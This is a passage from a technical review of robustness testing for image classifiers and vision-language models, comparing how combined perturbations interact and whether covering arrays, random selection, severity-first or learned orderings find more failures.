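Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, used the additive ratio in a small pilot. GPT-5.1 answered 482 questions about pictures containing text, such as receipts, documents and screenshots, and got 61.62% right on clean images. The pilot applied five perturbation families at medium severity, in all ten pairs. The second column below is calculated from the paper's ratios.

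| Pair | Sum of the single drops (points) | Joint drop (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation, snow | 6.6 | 12.7 | 1.91 |
| Elastic warping, snow | 3.9 | 5.8 | 1.47 |
| Glass blur, pixelation | 2.7 | 3.3 | 1.23 |
| Glass blur, snow | 3.9 | 4.4 | 1.11 |
| Colour shift, glass blur | 4.6 | 5.0 | 1.09 |
| Colour shift, snow | 8.5 | 9.2 | 1.08 |
| Colour shift, pixelation | 7.3 | 6.2 | 0.86 |
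| Colour shift, elastic warping | 4.6 | 3.5 | 0.77 |
| Elastic warping, pixelation | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.69 |
| Elastic warping, glass blur | 0 | 1.9 | undefined |

Pixelation and snow together lowered accuracy by almost twice the sum of their separate drops. The product rule with division by clean accuracy also shows that the pair did more damage than expected, since it predicts 55% and the model scored 49%. A strong practical reason to divide is that the rule otherwise predicts 34%, which would make the most damaging pair in the pilot look like two perturbations cancelling out.

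Most of the other ratios differ from additive by only a few questions. One question is worth 0.21 points, so the ratios of 1.09 and 0.77 are about two and five questions away from additive. In their main results, Cheng and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 60.58% for the same model on the same 482 questions, which is also five questions below the pilot's figure. Only pixelation with snow, about 29 questions worse than additive, shows a clearly larger difference. Using the lower clean accuracy would raise its ratio to about 2.5.

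The interaction may arise partly because the characters become unreadable. Cheng's group left pixelation out of their main benchmark because it made characters unrecognisable at moderate strength, and adding snow can only make them harder to read. They describe the pilot as supporting evidence from one model, one dataset and one severity level, not as a general result about combinations.

### Damage to text, images and sound together

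*Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that take text, sound, and images or video at once. Each model faced 29 joint conditions, with up to 273 multiple-choice examples per condition. Only three of the 116 joint scores were below the same model's lowest score under any single corruption. All three were for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, and they were lower by at most 1.09 points.

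That comparison understates the effect of combinations because the lowest single score always comes from severity 70, the highest on their scale, while many of the joint conditions use severity 30. The results for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus look quite different when the severities match. The table combines missing words in the text with noise in the image, and the additive predictions use Kang and colleagues' single-corruption scores.

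| Missing words | Image noise | Lower of the two single scores | Additive prediction | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| severity 30 | severity 30 | 72.2% | 70.9% | 68.0% |
| severity 30 | severity 70 | 70.4% | 69.0% | 63.0% |
| severity 70 | severity 30 | 64.1% | 62.8% | 70.4% |
| severity 70 | severity 70 | 64.1% | 60.8% | 65.9% |

In the first two rows, the combination did more damage than the sum of the two corruptions' separate effects. The ratio in the second row is 2.3, higher than for pixelation with snow. In the last two rows, the combination did less damage than the missing words alone. The rows depart from the additive prediction by three to eight points, but in both directions, so the average joint score is only 0.9 points above the prediction and shows almost no interaction.

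When the image was very noisy, all 14 models that Kang's group tested scored lower with a few words missing than with many. The group suggests that models may rely less on the text when it is visibly broken. Differences between the sets of examples may also contribute, because annotators removed the corrupted images and sounds they could no longer interpret from each condition separately.

Kang and colleagues also compared the average drop with the additive rule's prediction for each model and each combination of text, image and sound. The drop was smaller than predicted in all 16 cases, by 0.9 to 22.6 points, although five of these differences could be due to chance. In a further comparison using only examples whose original answer annotators still accepted after the corruption, the worst text corruption lowered performance by 10.7 points, the worst image corruption by 11.0, the strongest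 text–image combination by 12.0 and the strongest combination of all three by 15.5. Combined corruptions did more damage than single ones, but much less than the sum of their separate effects.

### Evidence on three or more families

The results so far leave little doubt that some failures appear only when perturbations are combined. There is far less evidence on whether many failures require three or more families of perturbations.

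Cheng and colleagues tested three combinations of three perturbation families. If three families have no interaction beyond their pairwise ones, the drop for the triple should equal the sum of the three pair drops minus the sum of the three single drops, because each family appears in two pairs.

| Triple | Largest pair drop within it | Drop predicted from pairs | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|
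| Colour shift, glass blur, snow | 9.2 | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| Colour shift, elastic warping, snow | 9.2 | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| Elastic warping, glass blur, pixelation | 3.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

No triple did more damage than predicted from its pairs. In the first two triples, accuracy was slightly higher with all three perturbations than with only colour shift and snow. But the prediction combines many noisy measurements. If each accuracy came from a separate sample of 482 questions, the standard error of the gap between predicted and measured accuracy would be about six points. Using the same questions for every measurement reduces that error, but probably not enough to make a gap of two points meaningful. The choice of triples also made a strong effect unlikely. Each includes at least one family that did no damage alone, and none contains both pixelation and snow, the pair most likely to show the effect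 of adding a third family.

Kang's group tested many more triples, but the selection of clips makes the comparison with pairs unreliable. For each of the four models, they added muted sound at two severities to the four text–image conditions in the table above, giving 32 comparisons. Accuracy rose in 24 of them, but muting is unlikely to help a model this often. Annotators had rejected 19% of muted clips at severity 30 and 35% at severity 50 as uninterpretable, which probably left the easier examples, as Kang's group warns.

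An older experiment by Mason and colleagues combined the most corruptions at once. They trained image classifiers on clean pictures and on pictures with one of six corruptions: lower contrast, blur, noise, inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation or a swirl. They then tested the classifiers on 160 ordered combinations, made up of 30 pairs, 40 triples, and 30 combinations each of four, five and six corruptions.

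The networks scored nearly as well on pictures with a single corruption as on clean pictures, so the product and additive rules would both predict high scores for every combination. With standard training, however, accuracy fell with each added corruption. It stayed far above chance for pairs but was rarely above chance for five or six corruptions. Mason's group did not test a no-interaction rule, but these interactions are large by either the product or the additive rule. Lost information cannot fully explain the drop, because no pair matched the accuracy on clean pictures, not even inverting the colours and rotating the picture, which are both fully reversible.

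This result is hard to generalise because the networks were trained on each corruption alone and never on combinations. It also does not show that any failure required three corruptions. A picture with six corruptions contains 15 pairs, and any one of those pairs might have been enough to cause the failure.

The indirect evidence is mixed. *TESTIFAI* predicted most triples fairly well from pairs, which suggests that three-way effects were modest on its benchmarks. Configurations of order 3 or 4 hold nearly half the places on *TESTNAV*'s fronts, but small losses from each perturbation could add up to that result without any interaction. Nobody appears to have published counts of how many perturbation families it takes to cause each neural network failure, like the counts of how many conditions it takes to trigger each software fault.

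### An experiment that would settle it

The driving example is small enough that a tester could run all 81 configurations on each of 1,000 photographs. For every photograph that the network gets right when clean, the tester would look for minimal failing configurations, meaning those under which the network fails but succeeds whenever one or more of the perturbed families return to level 0. For example, night with heavy rain and strong blur is minimal if the network fails under all three together but succeeds under each one alone and under each pair. Counting the minimal failing configurations of each order would give a table comparable to the one for software faults.

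If the network's output scores are available, the tester can also separate accumulated losses from a real three-way interaction. With a, b and c for the three families and 0 for the clean image, the three-way contrast is

$$\eta_{abc}-\eta_{ab}-\eta_{ac}-\eta_{bc}+\eta_a+\eta_b+\eta_c-\eta_0$$

It equals zero when the pairs fully explain the triple. For the photograph at the start of this section, it is −0.6 − 3 × 0.6 + 3 × 1.8 − 3 = 0, so that failure occurs only with all three families but involves no three-way interaction.

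Different results would favour different methods. If nearly all minimal failures had order 1 or 2, pairwise arrays would be enough to trigger them. If many had order 3 but the contrasts were close to zero, arrays would need a higher strength, but a predictor that adds up margins could still work from pairs. Large negative contrasts would count against both pairwise arrays and prediction from pairs.

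People would have to check the images behind the high-order failures, because a combination of perturbations can change the right answer even when none of them does alone. This happened in 8.3% of the joint tests with wrong answers in *VLTEST*, and a third perturbation could make it happen more often. In *Modality Fault Lines*, people's accuracy fell from 96.7% on clean examples to 80.4% under the strongest pair of corruptions and 76.2% under the strongest triple. A model whose answers vary between runs also needs repeated trials, because one chance error on a triple would look like a failure that requires all three families. Duan and colleagues handled this by calling commercial models five more times on each input and taking the majority result.

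Part of the experiment may need no new inferences, because Arif and colleagues have already run every four-family configuration on each of their five benchmarks. If they kept the result for each input, they could count the minimal failures directly, and people would still need to check only the images behind the high-order failures.

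## Whether covering combinations finds more failures than other ways of choosing tests

To compare ways of choosing tests, a tester can run every combination once, store the results, and look up what each smaller set of tests would have found. Wan and Wang did this with vision-language models in *M3-Test*. They took 1,500 questions about images from three public collections and altered both the image and the question. Five families of perturbations change the image (blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast), and five change the text (typing errors, hits on neighbouring keys, character errors like those in scanned text, spacing and punctuation, and capital letters). Each family has four levels above 0.

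Each question therefore has one clean version, 20 versions with only the image altered, 20 with only the text altered, and 20 × 20 = 400 with both. Four models answered all 441 versions of every question, giving about 2.6 million answers. An answer had to agree with a reference answer and be as short as the instructions required. A small language model graded the answers that did not match a reference word for word.

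### Discovery and residual failure

The comparison uses only questions that a model gets right when clean and under all 40 single changes, so any failure in the 400 combined tests is one that single tests missed. Call the number of these questions n. Let a be the number that fail at least one of the 400 combined tests (the affected questions), and d the number of affected questions that a smaller set of combined tests finds. Then

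$$\text{discovery}=\frac{d}{a},\qquad \text{residual failure}=\frac{a-d}{n-d}$$

Discovery is the share of affected questions that the set finds. Residual failure is the share of questions that pass the whole set but fail somewhere outside it.

Suppose ten questions pass all the single tests, and there are four combined tests, A to D:

| Question | Combined tests failed |
|---|---|
| 1 | A and B |
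| 2 | C |
| 3 | B |
| 4 | D |
| 5 to 10 | none |

Running A and B gives three failures, two of them on question 1. Discovery is 2/4, or 50%, and residual failure is 2/8, or 25%. Running B and D also gives three failures, so the two sets are equal on a simple count. But these failures are on three different questions, so discovery is 75% and residual failure is 1/7, or 14%.

In the real data, Wan and Wang first looked at two simple sets of tests. One has 25 tests, which pair each image family with each text family, both at level 4. The other has 100 tests, which repeat those pairings at each level from 1 to 4, with both families at the same level.

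| Model | Questions passing all single tests | Combined tests failed | Questions affected | Residual failure after the 25 tests | Residual failure after the 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 1.05% | 61% | 42% | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 0.30% | 21% | 9% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 0.51% | 29% | 14% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 0.42% | 26% | 11% | 7% |

For Qwen2.5-VL, the 25 most severe tests found 92 of the 155 affected questions. The other 63 were among the 448 questions that passed those tests, or 14% of them. Lowering the text change from level 4 to level 3 would have exposed more than half of those 63, because each level puts its errors in new positions.

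Most of these failures are real. When Wan and Wang reran the two Qwen models' failed tests, about 90% failed again. They also checked by hand 71 failures that were each the only one for their question, and judged 57 valid. They reran as many passed tests as failed ones, and 0.3% of the passed tests failed for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.6% for Qwen3-VL. Those rates are low, but so is the overall failure rate. The passed tests also came only from questions that had already failed at least one test, so nobody knows how many of the other questions would fail a test in a second full run.

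### The same budget spent in different ways

Wan and Wang then gave each method 25 combined tests per question. They counted only distinct inputs, because a text change sometimes leaves a short question unchanged. When one of the 25 most severe tests was a duplicate, the severity-first method used the next most severe combination instead.

The pairwise arrays treat image family, image level, text family and text level as four factors, so 25 rows are enough. Wan and Wang built 64 different arrays of that size. The table gives discovery:

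| How the 25 tests are chosen | BLIP-2 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 46% | 40% | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise array, average of 64 | 51% | 55% | 53% | 57% |
| Pairwise array, best of 64 | 60% | 64% | 61% | 67% |
| Most severe first | 61% | 68% | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from the other three models | 66% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

The average array beat random selection on every model, by 6 to 15 percentage points. Severity-first selection beat the average array by another 9 to 13 points, and no array beat it on any model. The best array came within one question of severity-first selection for BLIP-2 and Qwen3-VL, but a tester can't know in advance which array will be best. The worst array for Qwen2.5-VL found 41% of the affected questions, slightly fewer than random selection finds on average.

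The methods also differ in residual failure. Based on the average discovery figures, about 16% of the questions that pass a pairwise array would still fail on an untested combination for Qwen2.5-VL, and about 13% for Qwen3-VL. These shares are about 12% and 10% with severity-first selection, and 7% and 6% with the learned order.

### Why severe combinations found more

A pairwise array and the 25 most severe tests both pair each image family with each text family once, and differ only in the levels they use. The severe tests apply level 4 to both inputs in every test. The array has to spread its rows over all four levels, and applies level 4 to both inputs in only one to four rows.

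The 25 most severe tests contain 46 of the 121 pairs of values that the four factors have, a pairwise coverage of 38%. Even when duplicates were not replaced, those tests found 59% of the affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 63% for Qwen3-VL. The average covering array found fewer, although it covers all 121 pairs.

Wan and Wang explain this by calling covering pairs of factors and discovering failures "distinct objectives". A failure in their data belongs to a particular combination of all four factors, such as level-4 blur with level-3 typing errors. A pairwise array contains only 25 of these 400 combinations and does not guarantee that any particular one is included. Failures are more common at high levels, so testing those levels first finds them sooner.

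Failures also cluster by family. Blur combined with neighbouring-key errors had the highest failure rate in both Qwen models, 4.0% for Qwen2.5-VL and 2.4% for Qwen3-VL, among cases where the model had passed with each change alone. A learned order can run this pairing at several levels and skip pairings that seldom cause failures.

Spreading tests over all the families still helped in this experiment, although spreading them over mild levels mostly did not. Wan and Wang calculated that a tester with only three image families and three text families would find 57–58% of the Qwen models' affected questions on average by running all 144 combinations. A pairwise array over all ten families found 53–57% with about a sixth as many tests.

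### The cost of a learned order

The learned order ranks the 400 combinations by how often the other three models failed on them, on images not used in the test. Its advantage is largest when the budget is small. With ten tests per question, it found about 70% of the affected Qwen questions, while severity-first selection found about 30%, but by 200 tests the difference had almost disappeared. An order learned from each model's own earlier results did about equally well for LLaVA-1.5 and the two Qwen models, so the failure-prone combinations are largely shared between models. For BLIP-2, the gain over severity-first selection was small and could be due to chance.

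Learning the order from other models takes 327,000 to 420,000 model runs. Using it on a new model with 300 questions takes another 10,000 to 13,000, mostly for the clean and single-change tests. A tester could instead run every distinct combination on the questions that pass those tests. This would find every affected question and, going by Wan and Wang's figures for Qwen2.5-VL, take about 33,000 runs in total.

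A tester with no earlier results should therefore run all of a test this size. The learned order saves work when full results for earlier models exist, for example when a company tests each new version of its model. It applies only to the same families and levels.

A new release of a model still needs its own tests, because it can fail questions that the older release passed. Qwen2.5-VL answered 385 questions correctly in all 441 versions, but the newer Qwen3-VL failed at least one version of 78 of those questions.

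### How far the result reaches

Each combined test in *M3-Test* joins one image family to one text family. No test applies two changes, such as night and rain, to the same image. No test combines more than two families either, so the results don't show which method is best at finding failures that need three or more.

Severity-first selection is also easier with only two families. The highest levels are fairly mild, and combined changes lowered the models' accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average. If ten image families could be applied at once, the most severe configuration would have all ten at full strength, and the image might be unrecognisable. *TESTNAV* had this problem when it searched only for damage.

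The arrays also differ from those in most of the earlier examples, such as the driving example, where each family is a factor and a row usually applies several families at once. Wan and Wang did not try arrays of strength 3, which would need at least 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 rows.

The four models have between 2.7 and 8 billion parameters and are much weaker than current leading models. Larger models may fail less often or on different combinations. But the methods ranked in the same order on all four models, even though BLIP-2 was far less accurate than the others.

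### When an array beats random selection

Studies of ordinary software are more favourable to covering arrays. *An Empirical Comparison of Combinatorial Testing, Random Testing and Adaptive Random Testing* used nine real programs and 1,683 test scenarios, which differed in how much the tester knew about the program. According to Klück and colleagues, arrays detected failures better than random testing in 98% of scenarios when the tester knew which settings cannot occur together. They also cite Arcuri and Briand's *Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing* (2012) as showing that random testing can do arbitrarily worse than arrays when such constraints exist. Image edits seldom exclude each other, so most of this advantage would not carry over to them.

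The gap is smaller when tests are judged only by whether they include the combination that causes a failure. *Combinatorial testing, random testing, and adaptive random testing* found that the methods normally differed by only 10% to 30% when the strength of the array equaled the number of factors involved in the failure.

A calculation for ten families at six levels gives a similar gap, and also shows when it disappears. Compare the 51-row pairwise array with 51 random rows:

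| What causes the failure | Chance that the array finds it | Chance that random rows find it |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of levels, every time it occurs | 100% | 76% |
| One pair of levels, 30% of the times it occurs | at most 39% | 35% |
| One combination of three levels, every time it occurs | at most 24% | 21% |

The second row of the table is closer to a neural network, where the result also depends on the photograph and on the other families in the test. The array has 51 tests for the 36 pairs of levels of any two families, so most pairs occur only once. Each occurrence has a 30% chance of exposing the failure, so guaranteeing that the pair occurs at least once adds only a few percentage points to the chance of finding it. In the third row, each test contains 120 triples, so 51 tests can contain at most 6,120 of the 25,920 possible triples, which is only slightly more than 51 random tests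 contain on average.

These figures treat all levels alike, as random selection does. Severity-first selection does better in *M3-Test* because high levels are more likely to cause failures.

### Coverage as a predictor of faults

Another way to judge coverage is to check whether test sets with higher coverage find more faults. Qin and colleagues did this with sets of 2 to 50 tests on eight ordinary programs. Three-way coverage was the best predictor on average, explaining about 59% of the variation in the share of faults found (an average R² of 0.59). The figure varied widely, from 95% in one scenario for the search program grep to 4% in one for the compression program gzip.

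The average probably overstates the benefit of covering combinations. Qin's group pooled test sets of different sizes, and a set of 50 tests will usually cover more combinations and detect more faults than a set of five. In three of the programs, they also counted a fault as detected whenever a test contained one of the value combinations linked to it, which ties detection to coverage by definition.

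Discrepancy, which measures how evenly tests are spread over the space of possible settings, did almost as well as three-way coverage even though it ignores combinations. In the 20 scenarios where Qin's group could compute it for random test sets, its average R² was 0.53, compared with 0.56 for three-way coverage. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making tests varied, which a tester can do without a covering array. All the test sets in the study came from random selection or a version of it that favours varied tests, so the study did not compare covering arrays with other methods.

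### Many crashes or many kinds of crash

Klück and colleagues compared covering arrays with a genetic algorithm that used earlier results, favouring scenes in which the car came closest to a collision. They tested two prototype emergency braking systems in a driving simulator, in scenes with up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians. They sorted crashes into five types, one for hitting the vehicle ahead and four for hitting either pedestrian with the front or the side of the car.

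They ran the search and random selection ten times each, with roughly 840 to 1,020 tests per run, to match the 978 tests of a pairwise array. They also ran one much larger array of strength 3. The figures for search and random selection are averages per run.

| Method | Tests | Crashes, system 1 | Crash types, system 1 | Crashes, system 2 | Crash types, system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | about 970 | 198 | 3.3 | 397 | 3.4 |
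| Random selection | 978 | 39 | 2.8 | 34 | 3.1 |
| Pairwise array | 978 | 36 | 4 | 77 | 5 |
| Array of strength 3 | 21,418 | 1,851 | 5 | 1,898 | 5 |

The search found at least five times as many crashes as the pairwise array, but fewer types of crash. Klück's group explain that crashes with the first pedestrian were easier to cause in system 1, so the search concentrated on them and rarely found crashes with the second. A tester who only wants to show that a system is unsafe would therefore prefer the search, but one who has to fix every weakness would learn more from the array.

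In system 2, neither the search nor random selection produced a frontal collision with the second pedestrian in more than 9,000 tests each. The strength-3 array produced 286 such collisions, or 1.3% of its tests. At that rate, 9,780 random tests would have produced about 130, so chance cannot explain why random selection produced none. The array has to combine every speed and position of the second pedestrian with every value of the other factors, so it probably contained many more scenes with a second pedestrian than random selection did.

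The result for the pairwise array is less certain because Klück and colleagues ran only one, and it produced that type of collision once in 978 tests. Another pairwise array could easily have missed it. The five crash types are also broad, so one type may include several different faults. Klück and colleagues do not say whether either braking system contained a neural network.

Coverage was unrelated to the number of crashes. The search had the lowest pairwise coverage, about 75%, compared with 80% for random selection. This agrees with *M3-Test*, where a set with 38% coverage found more failures than the average array.

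### What coverage allows a tester to claim

Defenders of covering arrays can reply that testing has other aims besides finding the most failures. Klück's group points out that if a search finds no failure, the tester learns nothing definite, because the search may have missed the region where failures occur. If a covering array finds none, the tester can at least state that the system passed a test with every combination of t listed values. NIST makes a similar argument for measuring coverage, which, unlike hours of testing or miles driven, also identifies the combinations that the tests missed.

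This matters most when someone other than the tester has to judge the testing. A regulator can check a coverage figure against the list of factors without trusting the tester's search settings. Repeating an easy test many times also doesn't raise the figure.

But the claim is only about what the tests contained. In *M3-Test*, a tester could truthfully report that a question had passed tests with every pair of family and level values, and the question would still have a 13–16% chance of failing elsewhere on the Qwen models. Any fixed list of tests also supports a precise claim. Someone who runs the 25 most severe tests can report that a question passed with every pairing of image family and text family at full strength, and on these models that question is less likely to fail elsewhere.

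NIST says that testing all combinations of five to seven factors can provide high assurance, and it does not recommend stopping at pairs. The weak result for pairwise arrays therefore does not contradict its advice. But the array in *M3-Test* has only four factors, so the highest possible strength is 4, which would require all 400 possible tests.

### A replay that would settle the question

The most useful next experiment would repeat *M3-Test*'s method with several families of perturbations applied to the same input. If Arif and colleagues kept the result for each input from their full runs of four families at six levels, this would need no new runs of the networks.

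A researcher would start with inputs that a network gets right both when they are clean and when they are changed by any single family. The researcher would then use each method to choose 37 tests, the number in the smallest pairwise array for four families at six levels. The methods should include many different arrays, random selection, severity-first selection, running pairs before larger combinations, and a short search such as *TESTNAV*'s. A second round with 216 tests would allow arrays of strength 3.

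Discovery and residual failure would show which method finds the most vulnerable inputs. The researcher should also count the different combinations that cause the failures, since Klück's results show that a method can find many failures of few kinds. People would have to remove configurations that make the input unrecognisable, and every method would choose from those that remain. Otherwise, severity-first selection could score best simply by choosing configurations that leave nothing to recognise.

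If arrays then found clearly more affected inputs than random selection and at least matched severity-first selection, testers would have good reason to use them to find failures. If they did no better than random selection, they would mainly be useful as a record of what the tests covered.

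## Which combinations are fair tests

Coverage and the number of failures both depend on which combinations the tester allows. Some combinations are impossible, such as heavy rain falling on a dry road. Others can occur but make the image unreadable even to people. Still others leave the image readable but are so rare that failures on them affect almost no one.

| Combination | Effect on the coverage figure | Effect on the failure count |
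|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Full coverage is out of reach unless the tester removes it from the total | Adds failures that cannot happen in use |
| Unreadable | Counts as tested, although the result reveals little about the network | Adds failures on images that may not contain the answer |
| Very rare | Counts as much as an everyday combination | Counts as much as an everyday failure |

### Forbidding a pair

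Testers exclude impossible combinations with constraints, which are rules about which levels cannot occur together. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2019) defines a constrained covering array as one in which every row obeys the constraints and every t-way combination they allow appears at least once.

Suppose the camera in the driving example never produces high sensor noise by day, because it has plenty of light. In the nine-row array, only row 2 (day, light rain, mild blur, high noise) breaks this rule. The tester cannot just delete that row, because each pair occurs only once in the array and five legitimate pairs would be lost too: day with light rain, day with mild blur, light rain with mild blur, and high noise with each of light rain and mild blur.

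Changing the noise in row 2 to "none" keeps the first three of these. One extra row restores the two that involve high noise:

| Row | Light | Rain | Motion blur | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (changed) | day | light | mild | none |
| 10 (new) | night | light | mild | high |

With the other eight rows unchanged, the ten rows cover all 53 pairs that remain.

No nine-row array could do this. Rain can occur with every level of light and every level of noise, so nine rows can cover each of those pairs only once. Day therefore appears in exactly three rows, and so does each noise level. Day can occur with only two of the noise levels, so one of them, say "none", occurs with day twice. That leaves one row with no noise, which would have to be both a dusk row and a night row. The rule therefore makes the smallest array longer, even though it removes nine of the 81 configurations.

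Constraints can make an array shorter or longer. Serra and colleagues give examples with on–off factors, which can be adapted to weather. If a tester never combines rain, snow and fog with each other, three tests cover all the allowed pairs of settings, one for each kind of weather. Without that rule, the tester needs four. But if the tester adds night, which can occur with any of them, each kind of weather needs one test by day and one at night. That makes six tests, compared with five without the rule.

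Such effects make the smallest array hard to find. For on–off families without constraints, a formula gives its size and a simple recipe builds it. Serra's group point out that the problem becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. This matters little to most testers, who can accept a few extra rows. Array generators usually check each level against the constraints before adding it and skip any that would break one.

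The program must also derive any rules implied by the written ones. In the pedestrian scene of Gladisch and colleagues, one rule was that wet roads always reflect light. If a tester added the rule that rain always makes the road wet, the two rules together would exclude rain without reflections. A program that did not derive this would keep searching for a valid test with rain and no reflections.

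### When an invalid test stays in

If an invalid test cannot run, the valid combinations in it also go untested, which Wu's group call a masking effect. If the tester left row 2 of the driving array unchanged and discarded its result, the remaining rows would test only 48 of the 53 allowed pairs (91%), but the report might still list full pairwise coverage.

Ordinary software often reports an error when a test input is invalid. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of a square-root function that receives a negative number. But an animal classifier given a picture of a car just returns the name of an animal. A tester who has not excluded such images in advance will probably record the answer as an ordinary failure.

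Too many rules are also a problem, because the tests then leave out combinations that might cause failures. Wu and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which exclude tests that can't run, from soft ones, which exclude combinations a tester judges not worth testing. Most constraints on image edits are soft. For example, an editing program can add heavy noise to a daytime photograph, and a camera with a failing sensor might produce a similar image.

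The driving dataset *SCOPE* (2024) includes rain at night but leaves out fog at night because it is "less likely". That is a reasonable way to save effort, but it treats an uncommon condition as if it were impossible. A tester could then report full coverage of the allowed pairs without testing fog at night.

### Measuring image quality automatically

Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the labels the network chooses from. If "dog" is one of those labels, a heavily edited photograph that obviously shows a dog is valid even if it looks unrealistic.

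Asking people about every image is expensive, so Arif and colleagues tried automatic scores to measure input quality for all 1,296 configurations of four perturbation families on each of their five *TESTIFAI* benchmarks. For images, they used KID (kernel inception distance), which is close to 0 when the altered images as a group resemble the originals. For the question pairs, they used BERTScore, which is higher when the altered text keeps more of the original meaning.

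The sum of the severity levels is a poor guide to whether a combination is a fair test. With four families at levels 0 to 5, the sum can reach 20. Arif's group show two altered versions of one photograph, both with a sum of 10. The version with four perturbations, at levels 1, 1, 3 and 5, has a KID of 0.043 and is probably valid. The other has only three perturbations but a KID of 0.088, and is probably not valid. On the same benchmark, some configurations with a sum as high as 14 still had a low KID. A limit of 10 on the sum would therefore have discarded usable tests and kept bad ones.

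KID is also an imperfect measure of whether images are valid. Arif's group looked at examples from one benchmark and judged that images with scores up to roughly 0.06 were generally valid. But they also found pairs of images with the same KID, only one of which was recognisable, and near the boundary some images with worse scores were easier to recognise than images with better ones. One reason may be that KID describes a whole group of images rather than each one.

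They also trained a random forest on the 171 configurations of order 2 or less to predict the quality of the rest, as they had done for robustness scores. A tester can then calculate the average robustness under strong blur, for example, using only configurations whose predicted KID is below a limit. The average prediction error was close to zero on three benchmarks and about 0.1 on the other two. Suitable limits differ between benchmarks, but an error of 0.1 would make a limit like 0.06 useless. As with robustness scores, the forest also cannot predict a value worse than the worst in its training data, so unreadable images may pass the limit if four perturbations together distort an image more than any pair does.

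### Asking people

Riccio and Tonella compared two automatic validators with the judgement of 220 human assessors, using images from five programs that generate tests for classifiers. Both validators rely on an autoencoder trained on the same data as the classifier. The autoencoder reconstructs images well when they resemble its training data and badly when they don't, so the validator rejects an image if the reconstruction error is too large.

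The cut-off is partly arbitrary. One validator requires a second set of images known to be invalid, and its cut-off is the one that best separates them from the training data. The other lets the tester choose what share of normal images to reject by mistake, for example 1%.

The validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people 78% of the time. They had trouble with complex images, and with simple ones that looked unlike the training data but were still clear to people.

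Validators of this kind check only whether an image resembles the training data, so they can also pass an image whose correct label has changed, such as a 4 altered until it is a clear 9. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) therefore used 364 human assessors instead, with two assessing each image, and counted an image as valid or invalid only when both agreed.

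Other studies handled the problem less directly. The steering study's filter relied on the networks under test, *TESTNAV* traded off similarity against damage, and *VLTEST* used another model to reject candidates whose correct answer had changed.

Human checks are manageable if people look at samples of the images. In the driving example, 50 images from each of the 81 configurations make 4,050 images, or 8,100 judgements with two people per image. The share of readable images in each configuration could then be estimated with a standard error of at most about seven percentage points. That would be enough to find configurations that are mostly unreadable, but not to tell which individual photographs are readable.

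Excluding photographs that people cannot read can greatly lower the measured failure rate. Suppose the network gets 600 of 1,000 photographs right under a combination of night, heavy rain and strong blur, a failure rate of 40%. If people cannot read 250 of the photographs, and the network gets only 25 of those right, it fails on 175 of the 750 readable ones, or 23%. The readable photographs are probably also the easier ones, so a fair comparison with another configuration should use only photographs that are readable under both.

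### Images that people cannot read

Human readability is also an imperfect standard, because removing every image that people misread would remove some tests that a model can pass. *SpaceDG* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on questions about the layout of rooms, such as how far apart two objects are. People got 80.4% right on clean images but averaged 59.5% on images with one of nine kinds of degradation. Under motion blur they scored 50.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.0%. A smaller model that Zhou's group trained on degraded images averaged 66.1%, also above the human average.

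Unreadable images can also be fair tests if the correct output differs from the original label. A car's camera may show almost nothing on some nights, and the car should then slow down or report that it cannot see. One type of error that Zhou's group found in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was noting that the image was poor but still giving an overconfident answer. Testers will miss this error if they discard all unreadable images, and if they keep the images but accept only the original label, they will penalise a model for saying that it can't tell.

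### Hand-built mixtures

A tester can start from a few situations that seem realistic instead of ruling out bad combinations. Zhou and colleagues did this with six mixtures of their nine degradations. Each mixture has one main degradation at the benchmark's usual strength, and its other degradations are milder. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model, before and after training on *SpaceDG*'s data.

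| Mixture | Degradations | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night capture | low light, motion blur, low resolution | 31.5% | 55.8% |
| Hazy long-range view | haze, low resolution, motion blur | 36.2% | 65.1% |
| Wet lens in motion | water droplets, motion blur, low light | 32.5% | 55.6% |
| Backlit movement | over-exposure, motion blur | 44.7% | 68.3% |
| Motion and defocus | motion blur, defocus, low resolution | 39.8% | 65.7% |
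| Compressed portrait | defocus, JPEG compression | 37.4% | 63.8% |

The original model averaged 37.0% on the mixtures, compared with 42.1% on single degradations and 49.1% on clean images. The pictures in the night and wet-lens mixtures did not help this model, which scored 33.5% with no image at all. Those pictures probably contained useful information, because the trained model scored over 55% on them, but some of that gain may come from learning which answers are common. Zhou's group do not report how well people did on the mixtures.

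The six mixtures include 11 of the 36 possible pairs of degradations, and none of them includes lens distortion. Six tests are also enough for a covering array of nine on–off families, which would include all 36 pairs. But one test in the array given earlier applies every degradation at once, so it would combine low light with over-exposure, a nonsensical pair that the mixtures avoid.

Their realism also depends on their designers' judgement. Zhou's group give no data on how often the degradations occur together, and their pictures show indoor scenes, where a hazy long-range view must be unusual.

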